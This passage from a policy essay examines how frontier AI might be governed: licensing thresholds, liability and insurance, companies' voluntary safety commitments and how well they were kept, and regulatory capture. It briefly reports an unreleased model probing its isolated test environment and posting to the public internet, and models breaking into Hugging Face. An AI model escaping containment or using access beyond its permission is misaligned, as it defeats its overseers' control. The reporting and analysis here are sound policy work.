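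An independent tester who can examine the models and punish dishonesty would remedy both false alarms and rivals' silence about each other's flaws. Musk would involve the government only after a rival had flagged a problem, so officials might never hear about flaws that both sides had reasons to hide. His plan would work better if it supplemented outside testing rather than replacing it.

### Competition law and trade secrets

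Regular calls between the heads of rival companies would also raise antitrust concerns. American law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, and a good motive is not enough to excuse them. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding among engineers, despite the society's argument that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. An agreement among AI companies to delay their next models could face the same objection.

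Discussing a security flaw carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing on a release date, but a conversation about one could easily lead to the other. Companies could ask the Justice Department for its view in advance, or Congress could pass a narrow exemption for safety work. Public oversight can also reduce the risk. In 1975 the Supreme Court allowed members of the New York Stock Exchange to fix their commissions because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. The Standards Authority will not have that protection. It would have been very important for the body Hassabis originally proposed, because he wanted that body to be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown.

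Companies also have secrets to protect. Even without the model's weights, a rival with two weeks' access could ask the model thousands of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The rival would also learn what its competitor was about to sell. A company could limit the number of questions, or the rival could keep its reviewers apart from its developers, but either precaution would make a thorough review harder.

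Giving one neutral body access to every company's unreleased models would keep the secrets from competitors, but a spy could then find all the models in one place. The Council on Foreign Relations expects such a body to become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. Musk's plan gives the same access to several companies, so a spy would need to get into only the one with the worst security.

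### Liability and compulsory insurance

Under a liability rule, a legislature or court decides when a developer must pay for harm, the victims sue, and a judge or jury sets the damages. Buterin's version differs from ordinary liability mainly by holding more people liable: users, developers and the owners of hijacked equipment.

Compulsory insurance would ease the problem that a company can't pay more than it owns. It would make sure there is money for victims and give the insurer a reason to inspect the model before it causes harm. For example, if an insurer thinks a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, it has to charge at least $100 million a year to break even. If better safeguards would cut the chance to 0.2%, it could charge $20 million, so the developer should be willing to spend up to $80 million a year on them. The insurer becomes a kind of private regulator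 that loses money if it is too lenient.

But insurers price a risk from past claims, and no one has a record of AI catastrophes. Insurers also cap what they will pay. American nuclear plant operators must buy $500 million of private cover for each site and contribute to a shared pool after a large accident. Together these provide about $16 billion, and victims would depend on Congress for anything beyond that.

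In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way for liability law to cover larger risks. If a small accident revealed that a developer had risked something far worse, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. The risk of extinction could then affect a company's decisions even though nobody could sue afterwards.

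The sums quickly become too large to collect. At $1 million a life, a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone is an expected loss of $800 billion, more than nearly any company is worth. Weil's rule also works only if a small accident happens first and a court can estimate how close it came to disaster. Liability and insurance work well for harms like a stolen database or a damaged power grid, but for extinction they are only a supplement to rules that apply before release.

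### Licences for the largest models

Amodei's plan is the closest of the six to ordinary regulation. He wants a federal agency that could block AI releases from the day the agency opens, whereas Hassabis would start with voluntary review, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out. Under Amodei's plan, legislators would list the risks, and officials or accredited testers would check for them.

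How narrow such a licence would be depends on the threshold legislators set. SB 53 uses 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can sustain roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, so one chip would need about 69 million hours to reach that threshold. At $2 an hour, this would cost about $140 million, so a university or small start-up would not reach the threshold by accident.

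But many companies will cross it on purpose. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. It also estimates that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would cover only about 14 to 16 models a year. If each developer released two or three, the licence would apply to between five and eight companies.

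A moving line is therefore much better for a leader who wants to regulate only a few developers. Its flaw is that a dangerous model will fall below the line, without becoming any safer, once someone trains a much larger one. An agency could deal with this by also covering any model that scores above a set level on tests of dangerous abilities.

Hassabis would define frontier models by their scores on regularly updated benchmarks, which avoids counting operations. But a developer might try to make a model score just below the threshold. Hassabis expects companies to want the "frontier" label because of its prestige. That may be true while the review is voluntary, but companies would have good reason to avoid the label once it could keep their products off the market.

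A licence required only for release would not cover models that are never released. A government could build such a model for its army, and a developer can keep one for its own research. Kahn reports that OpenAI described in July 2026 how an unreleased model it was testing internally spent an hour looking for weaknesses in its isolated environment, then used them to post a result on the public internet. A licensing law meant to prevent loss of control would have to apply from the day a company starts using a model internally.

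## How well companies have kept their voluntary commitments

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight promises to the White House. They agreed to attack their own models to find weaknesses before release, share information about dangers with one another and with governments, and guard unreleased model weights against theft. They also agreed to reward outsiders who reported flaws, mark AI-generated images and sound, and publish what their models could and could not do. The last two promises, to study AI's risks to society and to help solve society's greatest problems, were vaguer. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues, but nobody was responsible for checking whether they did.

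### Scoring the White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for the answers in what each of the 16 companies had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the promises, which leaves unclear, for example, what a company must do to "protect children".

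The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 4 points (13%), although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Palantir gets no credit in the paper's text but full marks in its table, so the average score was either 17% or 23%. At least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about catastrophe, because anyone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

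A zero in this study means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company might protect its weights very well without disclosing how, and Wang and colleagues accept that full disclosure could weaken security. But at least one company met each of the three tests for weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

High scores can also be misleading. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and sound, partly because half of them had no models that produced either. Meta earned its child-protection point for working with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

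All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also advertises them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the government non-public information, by letting its testers examine their models. The study can't show whether the promises caused any of these actions. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the September group. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better.

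### The Seoul deadline

The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 accepted a stricter duty, to stop work on a model whose risks they could not control. Each also had to publish a safety policy by the February 2025 summit in France, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Four more companies signed later.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies before the Seoul summit, so they had little left to do to meet the deadline. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then and finished it in August. Days after the summit in France, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, concluded that companies had fallen short of their promises, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

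In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with published policies. METR is a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. Ten of the companies were among the original sixteen signatories. The other six signatories were not on the list, ten months after the deadline: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and China's Zhipu.

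That matters less for IBM, which does not compete at the frontier, than for Mistral and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai. Neither had published a policy by June 2026. Z.ai had promised one two years earlier, and its chief executive, Peng Zhang, had since signed a public statement calling for an industry-wide ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The British and South Korean governments, which had organised the Seoul summit, could not penalise either company.

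### Companies that rewrote their policies

A company that meets the deadline can still change its policy afterwards. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its policy in response to rivals. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape" and attaches four conditions. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, then announce any adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

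These conditions are better than none, but the third is easiest to meet in the situation the clause covers. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's unprotected model, each additional unprotected model adds little to the danger. Every company could truthfully find that its own change made no meaningful difference, and the public would be left without any careful developers to protect it.

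The same revision removed persuasion from the list of dangers OpenAI's policy covers. The company said it would deal with that risk through its other rules, such as limits on political campaigning. Fortune (2025) described this as replacing compulsory tests for disinformation with voluntary ones.

Anthropic made a bigger change on 24 February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause development under certain conditions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original policy, of September 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

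Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

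The second reason was that Washington had turned towards competitiveness and growth, whereas Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer. The third was that a company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody could yet secure model weights against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security agencies.

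The new policy also rests on the argument that developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if careful ones paused alone, according to the passage that PC Gamer quotes. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

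In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish a plan for improving safety and to grade its own progress. It also promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside experts reviewing the reports in some circumstances. These additions are useful, and admitting that a promise has become unrealistic is better than quietly breaking it. But the blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. The company had withdrawn its promise to pause before it had to keep it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July.

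Anthropic kept the commitments that didn't threaten its competitive position. It had added filters against weapons advice at what it called reasonable cost, but it dropped its commitment to pause, because pausing might have put it behind the leading AI companies. If Kaplan's reasoning is right, every company in a race will face the same choice, and companies will be least likely to keep voluntary commitments when the danger is greatest.

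OpenAI has since tightened its policy. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company began another rewrite in August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face, and introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to its computing costs. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cyber skills. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The 2025 policy requires safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release, so reaching a threshold set in advance gave OpenAI new obligations.

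Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of their most advanced reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, before continuing it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company let four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its safeguards from inside in November. Both are improvements, but they came after an embarrassing accident, and OpenAI can end the assessments at any time.

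### The grades for 2026

The most recent broad scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F, using 37 indicators in six areas. The cutoff for evidence was 3 June, and most of it came from public documents, though five companies also answered a questionnaire. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades to get each company's overall grade.

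| Company | White House promises met, end of 2024 | Safety policy promised in Seoul | Overall grade, July 2026 | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Published | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | Published | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | Published | C | D |
| Meta | 67% | Published | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | Not published | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | Did not sign | D− | F |
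| xAI | Did not sign | Published | F | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Did not sign | F | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Not published | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have warned about losing control of such systems, and their companies got their worst grades in this category. The reviewers found no explicit strategy at any of the three, though they credited the companies for their research and their support of outside researchers.

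The reviewers also concluded that Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so it is not a neutral judge. Companies can earn credit in its index for answering its questionnaire or endorsing the statement against superintelligence that it organised. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. But anyone can check the criticism of the weakened promises without relying on the grades, by comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's old policies with their new ones.

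Outsiders can measure disclosure much more easily than safety. The Future of Life Institute admits that it has to assume companies' official reports are true, and it cannot see how much they spend on protecting model weights. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company runs a broad range of tests, but a high score for testing does not prove that a company can contain the systems it tests. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in that same month.

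Low marks are more informative about accountability, because outsiders can't tell when a company breaks a policy it hasn't published. Even the best companies had gaps. None of the nine had run controlled experiments on whether its flagship model helped people cause serious harm, and almost none had let a truly independent expert check its safety tests. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing was complete only after staff had been using a model widely for some time.

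### Chemical plants and nuclear plants

Older industries have much longer records of self-governance. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry. The industry's main American trade association had responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme every member had to adopt. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies chose their own targets for cutting pollution and graded their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

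In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether this worked. They used data on the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of the same size in the same industry.

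Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and members then cleaned up more slowly than non-members. A stricter test that followed companies as they joined or left found no clear effect. King and Lenox therefore don't insist that membership made companies worse, but they found no sign that it helped. The industry's total toxic emissions still fell by nearly half over the period, so someone who looked only at that total could have credited Responsible Care with the drop.

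The study covers emissions, so it cannot show whether members had fewer accidents. It suggests that a voluntary programme can fail because membership makes careless companies look more like careful ones, which gives outsiders less reason to put pressure on them. An industry spokesman replied in the Duke Chronicle (2002) that the old codes had been replaced by a modernised system and a compulsory security programme that outsiders would verify.

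After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, inspect and rate each plant, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with the rest. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who studied INPO closely and judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Government regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so the improvement was not due to INPO alone.

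The operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Federal rules require operators to carry property insurance, so a company that left INPO could endanger its right to run a reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", also backs the inspectors with its power to close a plant. INPO has twice shared a damaging assessment with the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

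The operators had other advantages. They were few, and regulation limited competition between them, so one company lost little by helping another. Frontier AI companies are few as well, but they compete fiercely. They choose their own thresholds, much as chemical companies chose their own targets, and no insurer or regulator can stop them from releasing a model because they did badly in a peer review. The industry's planned standards body would start without either. Andrew King later concluded that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have outsiders check compliance, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

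### What lawmakers took from the commitments

The best defence of the commitments is that they gave lawmakers something to copy. When Anthropic published its first policy in 2023, no law specified how developers should prepare for dangerous abilities that did not exist yet. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI then built on the same idea, as GovAI and Anthropic both point out. Companies had already written such policies and stayed in business, which made it harder to argue that the requirement was impossible to meet.

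This is an achievement, and it is consistent with the companies telling the White House they would keep their promises until regulation arrived. It supports the case of leaders who offered voluntary commitments as a first draft of the law much more than the case of those who offer them as a reason not to have one. When the companies signed in Seoul, Yoshua Bengio welcomed the agreement but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it, Tech Monitor reported.

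The laws also impose duties that companies had not taken on voluntarily. OpenAI reported in the institute's 2026 questionnaire that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident. SB 53 requires developers to report such incidents to the state within 15 days, and the RAISE Act requires them to do so within 72 hours.

But the state laws do not include the promise to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish separate documents to show how they meet their legal obligations, and OpenAI says its voluntary policy goes beyond those obligations. A company can still drop any commitment that appears only in its voluntary policy.

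## How to tell principle from self-interest

A company that drops a safety promise may never have meant it, or may have meant it until a rival pulled ahead. Leaders' statements about the law raise the same doubt. A leader holds a view on principle, rather than strategically, if he would keep it even when it cost him money. Nobody can test this directly, but economists have explained how companies profit from regulation and from appearing to regulate themselves. Their theories help readers decide which statements to suspect.

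### How companies profit from rules

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, and that officials run it mainly for the industry's benefit. He argued that American oil refiners had sought quotas on imported oil, rather than cash from the Treasury, because new refiners would have claimed a share of the cash. He expected any industry with enough political power to try to keep newcomers out, and noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

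The public puts up with this because each consumer loses too little to organise, whereas a few producers with a lot at stake organise easily. ProMarket (2021) traces that part of the theory to the economist Mancur Olson. It fits frontier AI well because the industry has only a handful of companies.

Stigler's evidence included the weight limits American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when lorries were taking short-distance freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a lorry to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, limits were looser where farmers owned many lorries, where railways mostly carried long-distance freight, and where the roads were good. The first two factors reflect private interests, but the third is a public reason, since heavy lorries do less damage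 to good roads. So even in Stigler's own example, the industry did not get everything it wanted.

Sam Peltzman, another economist in this tradition, takes the milder view that a rule can improve health or safety and still favour large firms (summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). For example, drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and big companies can afford the trials more easily than small ones.

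*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a large company might welcome a rule that costs it money. If the company tries to ruin a competitor by selling below cost, it loses money on every sale in the meantime. Raising the competitor's costs avoids those losses and can be profitable even if the competitor survives, because a rival with higher costs sells less and the large company can charge more. The strategy is profitable if the market price rises by more than the large company's own average cost. If a rule adds $1 to its cost per unit and $5 to its rivals', and the price rises by $3, the company earns $2 more on each unit it still sells.

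Bruce Yandle published the best-known version of the charge, *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), while running the staff of the Federal Trade Commission. Some years earlier, as a government economist reviewing proposed regulations, he had been surprised to meet industry representatives who feared he would get rid of costly rules. He compared them to bootleggers, who support laws that close bars on Sundays because they sell more when the bars are shut. Baptists support the same laws because they disapprove of drinking. Andreessen's 2023 essay applied this to AI, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and some AI company chiefs as the bootleggers. The comparison helps to explain why a law passes, but the bootleggers' support doesn't make the Baptists' argument against drinking any better or worse.

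A company can also profit by keeping a law from passing. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models an industry that prevents regulation by improving its own behaviour just enough. Companies first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether a campaign for a stricter law is worth the cost of organising it. Suppose, to simplify, that a law would be worth $100 million to the public but winning it would cost $30 million. The public would gain $70 million by campaigning, so companies can prevent the campaign by making voluntary cuts worth slightly more than that to the public.

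In the 1998 working version of the paper, Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on 17 toxic chemicals that the American government did not regulate. Factories released 40% less of them in 1992 than in 1987. Releases were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which the economists used as a measure of the threat of regulation. This threat may also help explain why King and Lenox found no clear benefit from joining the chemical industry's own programme, since members and non-members both faced it.

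In the model, both sides can end up better off under certain conditions, because nobody has to pay for a political fight. But the model assumes that companies cannot undo their voluntary improvements, as when they install cleaner equipment in a factory. An AI company can rewrite its safety policy whenever it likes. If the companies in the example dropped their programme a year later, the public would have nothing and would still need $30 million to campaign for a law.

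### What seventeen interviews found

Most accusations of capture in AI policy rest on anecdote. The most systematic attempt to gather better evidence is Wei, Ezell and colleagues' *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). Kevin Wei, who led the team and was then a fellow at RAND, held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with mostly American experts from government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. They cited six most often.

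| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews citing it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies lawmakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners, briefings and other lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding, computing power and posts | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts about models, or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
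| Status | Lawmakers' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence over how the press covers AI | 7 |

The numbers show how many interviews a channel came up in, not how well it works. Seventeen interviews are also few, and the experts were choosing from a list. Most of them worried that industry would get weak rules or none, whereas Stigler's theory suggests that big companies will seek heavy regulation to keep newcomers out. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of them, an economist, thought that regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered in a business where a single training run costs a billion dollars.

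A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company might want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new expense while its competitors have to catch up. This is Salop and Scheffman's strategy, and it would explain support for transparency laws from companies that already publish safety policies.

Wei and colleagues use "capture" only for outcomes that harm the public and result from industry's influence. Showing that a company lobbied for a law, or would profit from it, is therefore not enough to establish capture. Most of their interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy at the time.

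### A rule that costs $20 million

Suppose a law costs every frontier developer $20 million a year, regardless of the company's size. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, but half of revenue for one that takes in $40 million. The larger company might gladly pay if the law ruined the smaller one.

An exemption for small developers changes the sums. California's SB 53 is an example. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a revenue threshold of $100 million to the bill to avoid overburdening start-ups, and legislators later raised it to $500 million. If the invented $20 million law had the same thresholds, its cost as a share of revenue would be:

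| Annual revenue | No exemption | Exempt below $100 million | Exempt below $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| $120 million | 17% | 17% | 0% |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With the higher threshold, the law no longer protects the giant from start-ups. But a company whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million still takes on $20 million of costs for $2 million of extra sales. Mid-sized firms across the American economy face a similar problem. Trebbi and Zhang's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* found that the share of the wage bill spent on complying with regulation was about 47% higher at firms with around 500 employees than at the smallest firms. According to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*, the share at these mid-sized firms was also 18%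 higher than at large firms. Likely reasons include exemptions for small firms, fixed costs and uneven enforcement.

Real estimates of the cost of complying with AI rules are far below $20 million. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with the strictest draft of Europe's rules for general-purpose models would cost roughly €0.8 million for a model that cost €61 million to build, and €1.4 million for one that cost €2 billion. As a share of investment, compliance cost about 19 times more for the cheaper model, but still only 1.34%. The Future Society was campaigning for stricter rules and called its figures preliminary.

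Critics think such estimates are too low. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines a reporting rule proposed under President Biden. Officials expected compliance to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each, but trade groups objected that it would take much longer. These estimates also leave out delay, which under a licensing law could cost far more than paperwork. A reader who suspects that a company wants a rule to crush its rivals should therefore find out what the rule would cost those rivals.

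The type of cost also matters. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the traditional theory of raising rivals' costs deals with costs that rise with each unit a rival sells. A flat $20 million cost does not make a rival's next sale more expensive, so it helps the larger company mainly by driving a rival out or discouraging a new one from starting.

Europe's privacy law of 2018 favoured large firms, at least at first. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Garrett Johnson and colleagues, tracks the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15% for European visitors, and the market became 17% more concentrated because sites tended to keep the biggest suppliers. But AdExchanger's *Privacy Regs Like GDPR Hurt Competition In The Short Term, Study Finds* quotes Johnson's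 view that Google and Facebook were not celebrating. They had gained market share but lost business overall, so a company can gain share under a rule it would have preferred to avoid.

### Six tests

Dates are the easiest thing to check. A view that a leader held before he had a financial stake in it is more likely to be sincere, which is why Altman's 2015 posts are such important evidence. A later change of mind is more suspicious, but new evidence can justify it. If independent scientists changed their minds after the same accident or test result, the leader probably had a good reason to change his.

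Another test is whether the rule would bind the speaker. That depends on how his company's size compares with the proposed threshold, and on whether the rule covers models already on sale and those the company uses only internally. The rule may bind him but hurt his rivals more. A rule that spares him, like the capability threshold that Bryson criticised, may still be right.

Private lobbying can contradict public speeches. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private, and one of their interviewees said that trade associations generally lobby against any rules for general-purpose AI. American lobbying disclosures show which bills a company paid to influence, but often not what it asked for, so leaked letters and formal comments are more useful. Differences between a company's public and private positions can be innocent,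 since it may support a bill but lobby against one bad clause, or belong to an association it does not control.

A proposal specific enough to enact states who must obey, what they must do, who checks, and what happens to someone who refuses. A call for "sensible guardrails" includes none of this. Vagueness is forgivable early on, when nobody knows what a good rule would be, and a founder does not have to write like a legislator. It is harder to excuse after several years, especially in a company with a large policy staff. Detail can also mislead, since a lobbyist's draft may contain carefully worded loopholes.

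A leader's motives are easiest to judge when a legislature takes up a bill. He can support it, oppose it, stay silent or ask for changes, and the changes he asks for are often the best evidence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the concessions legislators made to opponents. They dropped mandatory independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and no longer required companies to publish risk assessments of models used only internally. Two business groups still opposed the bill, three more opposed it unless it was amended further, and Anthropic supported it.

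A leader who asks legislators to fix an unclear definition may want the law to work, but one who asks them to remove the auditor probably does not want anyone checking. Opposing a bad bill is consistent with wanting a good one, and a leader may sincerely prefer a federal law to fifty state laws. But if he opposes every bill that comes to a vote and favours only those no one has introduced, his preference has no practical effect.

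The last test is whether a leader has said in advance what would change his mind. An opponent of licensing could commit to accepting it if a model escaped its developer's control and damaged a hospital, and a supporter could say how many years of clean results would persuade him to drop it. The condition should be precise, and it is useless if it could be met only after the catastrophe. Amodei's condition that the risks become "more definite" was a weak one because it was vague.

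All six tests work better for companies than for individuals. A chief executive who wants strict rules may have directors and investors who don't, and they can overrule or replace him. His silence on a bill may therefore reflect their control rather than his own views, though a founder who controls the votes has less of an excuse.

### How much an answer should change a reader's mind

Amba Kak co-directs the AI Now Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. She thinks technology leaders can no longer oppose every rule because the public fears AI, so each of them tries to get "in the driver's seat". If she is right, leaders who sincerely want reform and those who are protecting their own interests will say much the same things in public.

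A speech praising regulation in general is weak evidence that a leader supports it on principle. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 leaders are principled supporters of regulation and 100 are strategic. If 90 of the principled leaders and 80 of the strategic ones give such a speech, 90 of the 170 speakers are principled, so the speech raises the chance that a leader is principled from 50% to 53%. A leader's response to a bill that would delay their own product separates the two groups much better.

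| What the leader does | Principled leaders who do it | Strategic leaders who do it | Chance that a leader who does it is principled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises regulation in general | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 53% |
| Supports a bill requiring what his company already does | 85 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 59% |
| Supports a bill that would delay his own product | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 86% |
| Opposes that bill | 40 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 31% |

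A behavior is stronger evidence of principle the more common it is among principled leaders relative to self-interested ones. Praise is only slightly more common among the principled leaders, whereas support for the costly bill is six times as common. Ten more speeches would add little evidence, because a leader willing to give one insincere speech will also give the others.

The same arithmetic shows how the tests go wrong. Suppose investors prevent half of the principled leaders who like the costly bill from supporting it. Then only 30 of the 100 principled leaders support it, while the other 70 and 90 of the strategic leaders oppose it or stay silent. The chance that a leader who withholds support is principled rises from 31% to 44%, so withholding support is much weaker evidence that he is strategic. Suppose instead that the bill would delay a leader's rivals even longer than it delays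 him, and 40 of the strategic leaders support it for that reason. The chance that a supporter is principled then drops from 86% to 60%.

None of these percentages is the chance that the bill is good. In 1986 DuPont, then the largest maker of ozone-damaging chemicals, endorsed international limits on them while developing substitutes it could sell. Governments agreed to limits the following year, and the ozone layer is now recovering. Even if DuPont had acted purely for profit, that would not have been a reason to reject the limits.

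### Investors who profit from having no rules

Critics usually aim the charge of self-interest at leaders who ask for regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, revives the theory that talk of extinction is a distraction from present harms. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that hasty AI laws may expose the public to regulatory capture, because regulators depend on dominant companies for expertise. Sacks, an investor himself, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of self-interest.

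But people also make money from the absence of rules. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said it would donate to political candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. An expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. The researchers also cite the firm among those whose accusations of regulatory capture seem self-serving.

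In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found 249 signs of corporate influence in 100 articles published around the negotiation of Europe's AI Act and three international summits. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common. They counted that claim as a sign of capture whether or not it was true of a particular rule, so the total is better evidence of how often people make the argument than of their motives.

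The compliance example offers a better check. Suppose an investor owns a tenth of each of 50 start-ups, and a law would cost each start-up $20 million a year. His share of the cost is $100 million a year, which gives him a strong reason to oppose the law. If legislators exempt companies with revenue below $500 million, his share falls to zero, and the law may even handicap his start-ups' largest competitors. If he then drops his opposition, it was probably about the cost. If he still opposes the law, he may be acting on principle, though he may also own shares in the large companies or expect his start-ups to outgrow the exemption.

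The six tests need only small changes for investors who oppose regulation. These investors often do well on the test of dates, because many founders disliked regulation long before AI made anyone rich. Andreessen Horowitz announced its political spending openly, which counts in its favour on the test of candour. But an absence of rules restricts nobody, so the reader has to look for some other occasion when an investor's principles cost him money. An investor who distrusts the state should also object when it subsidises his companies, buys their products without competition or shuts out their foreign rivals.

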